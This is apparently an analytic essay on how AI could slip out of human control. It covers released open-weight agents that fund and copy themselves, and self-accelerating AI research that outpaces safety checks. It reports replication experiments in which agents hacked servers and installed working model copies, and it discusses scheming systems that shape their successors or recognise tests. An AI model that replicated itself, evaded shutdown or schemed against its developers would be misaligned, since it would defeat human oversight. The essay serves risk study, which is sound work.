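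The delay in hacking ability probably matters more here, because an agent that can break into computers has more ways to get money and computing power. In mid-2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two leading open-weight models with earlier closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a gap of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 separate tasks, and the 7-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them, but they are closer to what a released agent would have to do. The simulations have no active defenders, though, so they can't show whether an agent would survive people trying to find it and shut it down.

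In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) found a similar gap for GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

The estimated gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models lag by 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. One likely reason is that public questions end up in training data. The shortest estimates may therefore understate the gap.

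An average delay is also a poor guide to how soon open models will match a sudden jump. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest advances in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its measurements did not predict whether open models would match them. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) partly answer that question in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Zhipu, can build complete attacks without human help, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but Epoch AI also ranks GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking.

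Anyone who has the weights also needs enough computing power to run them. The largest open-weight models need more than a home computer has, but renting it is not expensive. AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost $46 with one open-weight model and $1.19 with another, compared with about $85 with comparable closed models. Running an agent around the clock for months would cost far more, which excludes some pranksters but few organised groups. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

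N therefore rises when a capable model's weights become public, and again when an equally capable model can run on a gaming computer. It doesn't fall afterwards, because nobody can recall the copies. A company that publishes a model no better than those already available adds little to N. Bengio and colleagues warn in the safety report, however, that small increases can add up over successive releases, even if each one looks acceptable.

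The delay also gives defenders time to prepare. A released open-weight agent would face people who have known about its abilities for several months, so s should be lower than it would be for a model stolen on the day its developers finished it. If the delay keeps shrinking, defenders will lose some of that advantage.

### Agents that pay their own way

Ball argues that large AI models differ from nearly all other software because every copy needs a lot of computing power, which somebody has to pay for. People often picture a released agent as something like a computer virus, but a virus spreads at no expense to anyone except its victims. He calls the need to pay for computing power the only intrinsic limit on how far such agents can multiply. People would have to design any other limits.

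In *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), the researcher Dawn Song and her co-authors study agents that overcome this limit. They define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that acquires and allocates its own resources and needs no continuing human participation. It funds itself once its expected revenue covers its running costs, including computation, storage and the services it uses. It can then buy space on new machines and treat each one as disposable. It can also rewrite its own tools and strategies when conditions change.

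Ball adopts the term and considers such agents inevitable. He thinks today's best systems may already have the necessary abilities, which are largely those that make agents useful to businesses. He distinguishes self-sovereign agents from "rogue" ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 were rogue, but their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, where somebody could have shut them down. A self-sovereign agent has no single point at which it can be shut down, although it might make its money honestly. Ball warns that "a genuine loss of control event is entirely possible if we do not act".

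His own economic reasoning allows for a milder outcome. He expects honest freelance work to pay badly, because many agents would compete for it and drive prices down to what it costs to run them. Crime pays better, at least sometimes, so he expects many agents to turn to theft and blackmail. But he also describes a future in which working independently is not very profitable and few agents do it. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. An agent with human customers must compete with ordinary agents whose owners can vouch for them, and a thief attracts attention. Either could keep s low even without a major effort to hunt agents down.

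Ball works for a company that sells access to closed models, and he expects readers to suspect that his argument is a ploy against open-weight competitors. But he does not call for a ban on open weights. He thinks a ban would fail and that more open-weight models might help people defend themselves.

### Could defenders hunt it down?

That claim is part of a wider objection to the argument. Companies and governments have the strongest AI systems and far more computing power than any released model would have. They also control bank accounts, cloud services and the law. If a released model is six months behind the systems looking for it, it should lose to them. Some of the experts who consider loss of control implausible expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time.

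Some evidence suggests that defenders can use a head start. Fasano and colleagues report that Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to a limited group of trusted organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. Open weights can help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more.

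Hendrycks and colleagues had already answered this kind of optimism in March 2025, arguing that finding a flaw does not fix it. Power stations and waterworks often run software with known flaws for years, sometimes because the equipment cannot stop for an update and sometimes because the software's maker has closed. An attacker needs only one overlooked flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. The attacker's advantage is even greater in biology, since a pathogen can spread long before anyone has a vaccine. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, is more resilient. Even there, attackers may get in first. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update.

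Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI makes a similar point against Delangue in The Next Web's article. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which a hospital cannot do.

This reply is persuasive about damage but less so about survival. Hendrycks and colleagues were writing about terrorists who attack infrastructure, and such an attacker can succeed once and disappear. A released agent has to keep paying for or stealing computing power, and each payment or break-in is a chance for somebody to notice it. On the other hand, defenders have to find every copy, and Ball expects swarms to spread themselves over dozens of cloud companies, which would have to cooperate across borders with no established procedure. A single agent with a large model and little money looks catchable, but a well-funded group that starts many agents at once in several countries would be much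 harder to stop.

The defenders' models would improve over time, but an agent that can manage its own software could keep replacing its model with the newest open-weight one and stay about half a year behind the frontier indefinitely. The main disagreement is over whether a half-year lead is enough for the defenders, and Bengio and colleagues regard the balance between AI attack and AI defence as unsettled.

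The formula at least shows how effective defence would have to be. If publishing a model's weights raises the number of people able to release it from a thousand to a million, and each is as likely to act as before, then s has to fall to a thousandth of its former value to keep the risk the same. Better-equipped defenders might manage that against clumsy agents that support themselves with odd jobs, but it would be much harder against agents whose owners have money and have planned for attempts to track the agents down.

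## Models of AI research that speeds itself up

The British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for self-accelerating research in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" (quoted in Scribner, 2026, *What "RSI" means*).

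Good's word "unquestionably" was too strong. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, spells out a step that Good left implicit, in which each AI system creates the next. Such a chain could continue for a long time without speeding up. For example, if each system is twice as good at research as the last, but each improvement is four times as hard to find as the one before, each step takes twice as long as the previous one.

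The example that Hendrycks and colleagues gave in March 2025 has the same gap. Their 10,000 fast copies of an AI researcher would do the work of a million people, but they assume the resulting tenfold speed-up rather than derive it. The speed-up is modest compared with the increase in labour, since leading AI companies employ only thousands of researchers, but the example doesn't show whether the pace would then keep rising, hold steady or fall.

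*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) takes up that question. The paper appeared on 28 September, signed by more than 20 people, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Dawn Song, who also signed, is Meta's vice president of AI research, as Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close*. They wrote in a personal capacity, but several work for companies that are automating their own research.

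Chan and colleagues estimate how large an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, the length of a human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

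### The growth model

To work out what such a workforce would do to the pace of progress, Chan and colleagues use an equation that is common in the economics of innovation:

dS/dt = k · S^(1−β) · R^λ

S is the level of AI software, meaning both what AI systems can do and how efficiently they do it. The left-hand side is the speed at which S rises. R is research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is lower, progress less than doubles because the researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as software improves.

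Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software:

growth rate = k · R^λ / S^β

More research effort raises the growth rate of software, but the rate falls as software improves because researchers have already found the easy ideas. For growth to stay steady, R^λ has to rise as fast as S^β, so each doubling of effort brings λ/β doublings of software. This ratio is r, the returns to research effort. If r is 2, software doubles twice whenever research effort doubles.

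While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation, R rises in proportion to S, because software that halves the compute needed to run an AI researcher lets the same chips run twice as many. The growth rate of S is then proportional to S^(λ−β), so it increases as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. In that case, doubling the software doubles the research effort, which is enough for more than one further doubling of the software.

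If r is exactly 1, software takes the same time to double each time, like money in a savings account with a fixed interest rate. If r is below 1, AI systems still improve their successors, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

The following example sets β to 1 and assumes the first doubling takes six months. Each doubling then takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

| r | Change in length from one doubling to the next | Length of the tenth doubling | Total for ten doublings |
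|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 21 months | 121 months |
| 1 | None | 6 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.9 | 46% shorter | 16 hours | 13 months |

Ten doublings improve software about a thousandfold. They take ten years if r is 0.8 and under three if r is 1.2, so a modest error in r changes the estimate by more than seven years.

The model is no longer believable in the bottom row, because nobody could double the quality of AI software in 16 hours if testing an idea takes longer than that. Even at an r of 1.2, the equation implies infinitely many doublings in under four years. Chan and colleagues point out that this is impossible, since people or machines have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. An intelligence explosion would therefore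 end at some point, but nobody knows how much software could improve before then.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (in which AI systems learn by trial and error). Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. But the 90 per cent intervals for the three fields are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last lies entirely above 1.

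Chan and colleagues average the central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency takes 76 per cent as long as the last. They start from a recent estimate that every 4.5 months, better software halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as today.

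This result is as sensitive as the example in the table. If r were 1.1 and β were 1, the same tenfold speed-up would take about five years, and software would have to become ten billion times better along the way, compared with a few hundred times in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Physical limits might well end the process first. So a value of r barely above 1 does not guarantee anything people would recognise as an explosion.

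The λ of 1.40 is also suspicious. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, although Chan and colleagues expect additional researchers to duplicate each other's work. One likely reason is that companies were buying far more computing power during the same years, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from the chips. For example, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, brings large gains in big training runs but only fairly small gains in small ones. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this would make the historical r too high for a future in which computing power grows slowly.

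Other errors could make the estimate too low. Most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after a model's main training, such as teaching it to use tools. They also treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones, but a million mediocre physicists might never have found general relativity. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published in a field, which could make the result too high or too low.

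Starting from today's pace also makes Chan and colleagues' estimate of progress too slow in one way and too fast in another. It leaves out the jump in research effort when millions of AI researchers join a few thousand people. But today's pace also depends on yearly growth in computing power, which the model assumes has stopped. Extrapolations from measured speed-ups deserve similar caution. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses one to derive superintelligence within a year, but calls it naive.

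### Whether computing power would run out

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas, because they test a new training method by training models with it. A company with a thousand times as many researchers but the same datacenters can't run a thousand times as many experiments. Most of the disagreement about whether software improvements alone could cause an intelligence explosion is about how much this limit matters.

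A small change to the model shows what is at stake. Suppose research effort depends on both labour L and computing power C:

R = L^a · C^(1−a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of labour. If AI systems do all the research and C stays fixed, L rises with S, but R rises only with S^a. Growth then accelerates only if a times r is above 1. If r is 1.4, a must be above about 0.71. If half the weight is on computing power, a times r is only 0.7, so progress slows down even though r is above 1.

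In this version, clever researchers can still partly make up for missing chips by choosing experiments more carefully or finding faults in the code before running it. In reality, every idea may need its own large experiment, in which case additional researchers would just have to wait for chips.

Chan and colleagues summarise work by Whitfill and Wu (2025) on which description is closer to the truth. According to the limited data, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves, because they make each experiment cheaper but also let the company train a more advanced model for the same money. If useful experiments must grow in proportion to that model, the savings disappear.

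It is unclear whether they must keep up. Some methods work in small models but fail in large ones, so a small test may be misleading. But researchers already predict some properties of large training runs from very small ones, and a large automated workforce could look for better ways to do this. It would also have reason to look for improvements that need few experiments. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed and want companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running automated researchers.

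Eth and Davidson helped write the September paper, which cites their 2025 work for the idea of an intelligence explosion through software alone. The paper's agreement with their view therefore adds less support than its long list of names might suggest, though it also includes the evidence on the other side.

A shortage of chips would not guarantee that people keep control of AI either. Even with an r below 1, a sudden increase in research effort speeds up progress at once, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. If the initial jump is large, it could take years to fade. Whether safeguards keep up depends on how fast new models arrive during that time, and even a temporary fivefold speed-up would leave less time to test each one.

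### Data, people and training time

AI models also need data to learn from, and Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies have found a partial substitute, in which a model tries many solutions and learns from the ones that a computer confirms as correct. AI research suits this method because an AI agent can change a piece of training code and test whether it works better. Biology suits it less because experiments have to wait for cells to grow. AI systems might therefore become superhuman at programming, and perhaps at hacking, while remaining unremarkable at laboratory work. That would rule out some of the worst scenarios for a while, but the first skills to develop would include those most useful for getting past a company's safeguards.

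Work that only people can do also limits how much AI can speed up research. If AI systems take over 90 per cent of a research project and finish their share instantly, the remaining 10 per cent still takes as long as before, and the project goes at most ten times as fast. For progress to keep accelerating, the human share has to keep shrinking. Davidson and three co-authors (2026) found that sufficiently fast automation could in principle keep progress accelerating if it covered hardware research as well as software. Nobody has good data on which tasks will take longest to automate.

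Training also takes time, currently three months or more for the largest models. This limits how quickly companies can produce completely new models, however many researchers they have. Companies can partly get around this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training. They could also use more efficient methods to shorten the training run, but the new model would then be a smaller advance. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these workarounds can help.

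Despite these constraints, they conclude that a path to an explosion exists and is consistent with the evidence. They judge that the gains from automation are not yet large enough to start one, though newer systems are probably getting close. The case that r is above 1 is decent, but the case that computing power won't run short is weaker. A company planning its safety work can't count on slow progress, but the models don't justify expecting an explosion.

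### When safety checks fall behind

The growth model has no variable for safety, so getting from fast research to loss of control requires an additional assumption. Suppose a company puts a new generation of its AI model to work on research every six months, and a thorough safety check takes two months. The check ends four months before the next generation arrives, so staff have time to correct the problems they find and apply what they learned to that generation.

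If research goes ten times as fast but the check still takes two months, each generation lasts 18 days. When the check of the first generation ends on day 60, the company is already using the fourth. By then, any flaw in the first could have influenced the three generations that followed.

If the company hired enough testers to run four teams in parallel, it could check every generation, but each result would still take 60 days.

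The growth model gives a rough estimate of when this would happen. If each doubling of software counts as a generation and r is 1.2, a two-month check fits within each of the first eight generations, which together last about 31 months. With Chan and colleagues' average figures, the fourth doubling takes only two months and begins within the first year. In both cases the checks work well at first, so a company could gain confidence in a testing routine while the routine was becoming too slow.

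The example is less worrying if every generation needs a three-month training run, because generations then can't shrink to 18 days and there is always time for the two-month check. Companies could reach the faster schedule only by improving existing models or shortening their training runs. A shorter check may be enough for an improved model that closely resembles its predecessor. But somebody has to establish that the resemblance is close enough, and several small changes in a row can add up to a large one.

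People may run out of attention for supervising AI research even before they run out of time. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* tries to estimate how much research output people would have to supervise. If 2,000 employees oversaw 2 million AI researchers, the low end of Chan and colleagues' range, each employee would be responsible for 1,000 of them and would have about 29 seconds of an eight-hour day to review each one's work. In practice, the employees would read summaries written by other AI systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) discusses the idea of a critical threshold of understanding below which human oversight becomes empty. People below that threshold might still approve every step without being able to tell a good one from a bad one.

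Ord makes the related point that automated research may speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, a company's own deliberation, and society's ability to understand and respond. For example, a quarterly board that used to meet twice in each AI generation would see five generations pass between meetings at the new pace, unless it changed how it worked.

A company can avoid the problem by waiting for each check to finish before building the next generation. If a generation takes 18 days to build and 60 days to check, a new one arrives every 78 days. The company keeps its safeguards but loses about three-quarters of its speed, which is hard to accept if a competitor isn't waiting.

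### Misalignment passed from one generation to the next

Late checks matter most if a fault in one model can spread to the next. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could begin with AI systems that a company uses only internally, especially "scheming" systems, which covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. A company might unknowingly use such a system to automate its research, or even to replace its safety researchers. The system could then gain access to more and more resources unnoticed.

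An automated researcher can shape its successor in several ways. It may write or select the training data, and Scribner reports that researchers have found some unwanted traits passing from one model to another this way. It may also design the scoring rule that rewards the successor during training, grade its answers, or write the code that monitors it. People do all these jobs today, or at least check them. The more of them a company automates, the fewer chances its staff have to notice a problem.

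Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) collects pathways of this kind and states three conditions for them: the company uses the AI system for AI research, the system is highly capable, and it is misaligned and inclined to scheme. The map covers only pathways that the system carries out itself, so it leaves out cases such as an employee smuggling out a model. It does not assume that the system acts perfectly or escapes detection.

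Companies openly say they meet the first condition, and they are working towards the second. Most of the uncertainty is about the third. Apollo Research argues that a developer could meet it without knowing, because a scheming system hides its intentions. That is a good reason to look for scheming, but it can't show that scheming is likely, and describing possible pathways does not estimate how often anyone would follow them.

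Developers don't know how to give a model exactly the goals they want, and a scheming system might have the same problem when building a successor. The successor could then share neither the system's goals nor the developers'.

Faults can accumulate without any scheming. Suppose each generation has a 95 per cent chance of preserving what its developers intended, and nobody corrects the failures. The chance that those intentions survive ten generations is about 60 per cent. Raising each generation's chance to 99 per cent raises the overall chance to about 90 per cent. Ten generations take five years at the old pace and six months at the new one, so faster research leaves much less time to notice drift that might have happened at either pace. These figures are illustrative, and a single effective check could undo earlier damage.

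### Whether AI could speed up safety work too

A company with millions of automated researchers can assign some of them to safety. According to Fortune (2026), some people hope that self-improving AI will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts fear self-improvement. Chan and colleagues accept that AI systems could accelerate safety research, and report that such systems have already beaten human experts on one safety research problem.

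If AI made the two-month check ten times as fast, it would take six days, and the company would be in the same position as before. But suppose only half of the check can speed up, because the rest involves watching a model over several weeks and having people decide what the results mean. The check then takes 33 days, nearly two generations. For safeguards to keep pace, almost every part of the work has to speed up.

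Automated research could probably speed up some parts of safety work. Finding flaws in software is digital work with clear results, and Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence in cybersecurity could both move at the speed of AI. Showing that a model has no hidden goals is harder. A researcher can measure in an afternoon whether a training method is faster, but a model that behaves well in a test may be well aligned or may have recognised the test. Automated research is likely to go fastest where success is easiest to measure, which favours capabilities research over this kind of safety work.

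If the safety researchers are copies of the model they are examining, their work is also hard to trust, because they share any faults the model has. An older model that people have studied thoroughly would be safer, but it would fall further behind with each generation. Chan and colleagues regard reliable oversight by AI systems as an unsolved problem.

Moving researchers from capabilities to safety has the further advantage of slowing capabilities progress while speeding up safety research. In the growth model with a λ of 1, moving half of the capabilities researchers halves the pace of capabilities progress. The reply is therefore strongest for a company that is willing to lose some speed in exchange for safety.

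### Whether losing control is "the default"

Hendrycks and colleagues go further than most, writing that if people start a "full-throttle" intelligence recursion, losing control is "highly likely and the default", even with the best existing safeguards. They give three reasons. First, controlling the process requires controlling its first step, and safeguards for current models are not very reliable. Second, nobody can test the later stages at full scale without risking losing control. Third, there may be only one chance, because people who have lost control can't go back to a safer version.

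These are good reasons to expect trouble, but they don't establish a probability. The second is the most persuasive. Engineers usually make a technology safe by letting it fail on a small scale, and a recursion may produce few small failures that resemble the large one. The first depends on how good safeguards are when a recursion begins, and they could be better or worse than in March 2025. The third describes how bad a failure would be but gives little evidence of how likely it is.

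Other authors make weaker claims. Chan and colleagues write that automating research could severely increase the risk of losing control, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full self-improvement "might increase the risks". Both claims allow that a company could automate its research and keep control of it.

The claim applies only to "full-throttle" research. In the example with the safety checks, the company loses control because it starts each new generation before it has examined the last, so the claim does not cover a company that waits. Hendrycks and colleagues compare control to steering a large institution, which takes time because it requires continual correction.

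Whether a company would take that time depends partly on its rivals. If it is three months ahead, a single two-month check uses up most of its lead. Stix and colleagues expect automated research to increase the pressure not to wait, because the leading company can use its AI systems to extend its lead. They also think companies may increasingly keep their best systems to themselves, in which case a company could not tell how large its lead was or whether it could wait without losing it.

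## What laboratory experiments show

Laboratory experiments can test parts of each route. Deliberate release leads to loss of control only if the released agent can sustain itself. Self-accelerating research does so only if AI systems can do the research and people's understanding and safeguards fall behind.

Laboratory experiments are more informative about deliberate release than about self-accelerating research. Someone who releases an agent also tells it what to do, so researchers can give a model the same order in a safe setting and see how far it gets. They can therefore learn most of what they need to know about the model by testing its abilities. In a company's research programme, nobody orders a model to copy itself or deceive its testers, so those abilities matter mainly if the model uses them unasked. Researchers therefore also need evidence about what models tend to do without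 being told, which is much harder to collect.

### Replication tests up to 2025

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) set out what autonomous replication would require. An AI system would have to make money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, use it to get more computing power, and install its own weights and supporting software on new machines. It would not have to escape from its developer, because it might already have access to its weights. The definition therefore fits deliberate release, where a person has already made the weights available.

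Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai studied whether AI models could install working copies of themselves. Their first study, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), tested two language models. A trial succeeded if the model set up a separate copy without human help, and the copy worked like the original and kept running. This sometimes took more than 30 steps. A few months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues gave 32 systems ten tries each, and 11 succeeded at least once (*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, 2025). Larger models did better, with success rates of 10 per cent for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and 70 per cent for one with 123 billion. The researchers mainly chose open-weight models, because a copy of a closed model would still depend on its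 maker's servers and stop working when the company turned them off.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reached a much more reassuring conclusion. They tested stronger models on separate tasks related to replication, and the models completed few of the important ones. The results may differ partly because Pan and colleagues' systems copied themselves to a machine they could already access, which is ordinary work for a system administrator. An agent at large would first have to obtain the machine.

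Black and colleagues (2025) covered more of the problem with RepliBench, a set of tests on obtaining resources, getting weights out of a developer's systems, installing them elsewhere and staying there. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that on these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time has a 52 per cent chance of at least one success in ten, but it is reasonable for someone who can keep trying. Black and colleagues tested each skill separately, however, and an agent that can do every step separately may still fail to do them all in a row.

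The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 shows that success rates on the institute's replication tests, which are also simplified, rose from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025.

### The 2026 tests

In May 2026, Air and colleagues, from the research organisation Palisade, tested hacking and copying together. They told an agent to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy. They gave it no further help. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. The table gives results for seven of the ten models and leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

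| Model | Weights | Runs | Took full control of the server | Produced a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Closed | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Open | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Open | 31 | 81% | 13% |
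| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 48 | 58% | 33% |

The other three models came from OpenAI. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 never produced a working copy, while GPT-5.4, from March 2026, did so in 33 per cent of runs. With so few runs, some of the differences, such as the one between 19 and 33 per cent, could be due to chance, but the rise from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be explained that way.

The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead of copying themselves. Their results therefore show how well a strong model can do the work, and Air and colleagues use them to estimate what open-weight models may be able to do once they are as capable.

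The Claude models rarely failed to break in. Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 runs but transferred the weights in only eight, and only two of those runs ended with a working copy. Nine months later, Opus 4.6 transferred them in 35. Qwen3.5-122B failed most often at the handover from the agent that had broken in to a second agent that was meant to do the copying. After that point, runs usually failed because the agent ran out of working memory or the transfer took too long. Better supporting software might prevent some of these failures without any improvement in the model.

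Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs, so it produced a working copy in only 7 per cent of all runs, compared with 19 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. The 19 per cent figure is the relevant one for deliberate release, because someone who wants to release an agent will look for a model that doesn't refuse. A company that wants to know how its own model would respond to a forbidden order would also care about the refusals.

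Air and colleagues also tested whether the copies could copy themselves. They saved a successful copy of Qwen3.5-122B, set it to work on another server, and repeated this once more. It succeeded in 9 per cent of runs at the second stage and 6 per cent at the third. At those rates, an agent with one try at each of the three stages would complete the chain about once in a thousand times. But a real agent could try again. In a separate demonstration, the smaller Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain, spreading from one instruction across four machines on three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human involvement. Air and colleagues then stopped the experiment. The model runs on a single processor that costs one or two dollars an hour to rent.

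The researchers prepared all the servers used in these tests. Each had one flaw that was easy to exploit and none of the usual defences, and the agent knew which server to attack. Every target also had the expensive processors that the copy needed, which few computers on the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding suitable, vulnerable servers is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory. Their agents took computing power rather than paying for it, so the tests did not cover whether agents could earn money or pass identity checks.

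Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* worried less about an AI suddenly escaping control than about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. The test more closely resembles the criminal attacks, because a person gave the order. But criminals usually want to stay in control of their agents, and such an attack is a deliberate release only if the criminal does not want to keep that control.

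Anthropic published the newest results on 12 October 2026. According to Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could replicate from start to finish in simplified tests, from which Anthropic had removed some security steps. The company also expects that small models may be only months away from copying themselves onto household devices. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* mentions smart ovens and off-brand Android TV boxes. If this is right, the shortage of suitable servers would protect people much less, and no cloud company could cut the agents off. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down". However,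 these models would be much smaller than GLM-5.2 and might not be able to do much harm.

### What a success rate means outside the laboratory

A success rate of 19 or 33 per cent is not enough to tell whether agents would spread, because that also depends on how quickly copies disappear. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026) offers a simple model of this.

Suppose there are N copies of an agent. During a period of length τ, each copy tries once to make more copies and succeeds with probability q. A success adds κ copies on average. Over the same period, a fraction μ of the existing copies is lost, for example because defenders shut them down. The expected number of copies then changes at the rate:

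dN/dt = (κq − μ) · N / τ

The number grows if q is larger than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller.

Suppose each success adds one copy and defenders remove 20 per cent of copies in each period. The critical success rate is then 20 per cent. Starting from 100 copies, a model that succeeds 19 per cent of the time would have 99 copies after one period, while one that succeeds 33 per cent of the time would have 113.

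Real defenders may be much slower. Each replication in Air and colleagues' tests took 30 to 60 minutes, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. If one attempt takes an hour and half the copies last ten days, defenders remove about 0.3 per cent of copies during each attempt. The agents would then multiply even if only one attempt in a hundred succeeded. But a model that succeeds a third of the time on prepared servers might succeed far less than once in a hundred attempts when it has to find its own. Its success rate would also fall as it used up the easy targets.

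In this model, independent agents whose success rate is too low will die out no matter how many somebody releases at the start, though a larger population will last longer. *Ecology of AI Agents* contrasts them with collaborating agents, which do have a population threshold for takeoff. A well-funded group that starts enough cooperating agents might therefore succeed where a single person with the same AI model would fail.

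### Safeguards that survive retraining

Filtering the training data is the most promising safeguard against retraining, because safeguards that developers add later often just suppress knowledge the model still has. In tests using texts about biological hazards, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) found that filtering was more than ten times as effective against retraining as safeguards added later.

Other researchers have tried to make a trained model "unlearn" a dangerous subject. Casper and colleagues (2025) observe that even the best of these methods withstood only several hundred steps of hostile retraining, which a determined attacker could easily exceed.

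Nobody knows yet which abilities filtering training data can keep out of a model. Experiments are slow and expensive because researchers have to train a model from scratch to test each filter. Replication looks like a poor candidate for filtering. In Pan and colleagues' tests, only models above a certain score on a broad test of ability could replicate, and success correlated most closely with better reasoning, language and instruction following, all abilities that customers want. Removing texts about hacking might hinder agents that steal computing power, but it would also make the model less useful to people who defend computers, and it wouldn't stop an agent that pays for its servers.

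Filtering is therefore more useful for limiting what a released agent knows than for stopping it from spreading, and even that limit can last only until the agent finds the missing information online. To learn how well a safeguard holds, a developer would have to try retraining the model for harmful purposes before publishing it, and few do.

### How well AI systems do research

Most tests of AI research skill give an agent a problem with a measurable result, such as improving a model, an algorithm or a computing system. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports tests of seven leading models on 36 long tasks of this kind. The agents could come up with practical directions, turn them into working solutions and improve those solutions. The paper concludes that they work "more like engineering optimizers than fully autonomous researchers".

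That is a substantial ability, because much AI research consists of making something run faster or score higher. But people had chosen the problems and decided how to measure success. An AI system that does all the research would also have to choose which problems are worth solving and notice when a measure is no longer meaningful. As long as people do that work, their pace limits how much the research can speed up.

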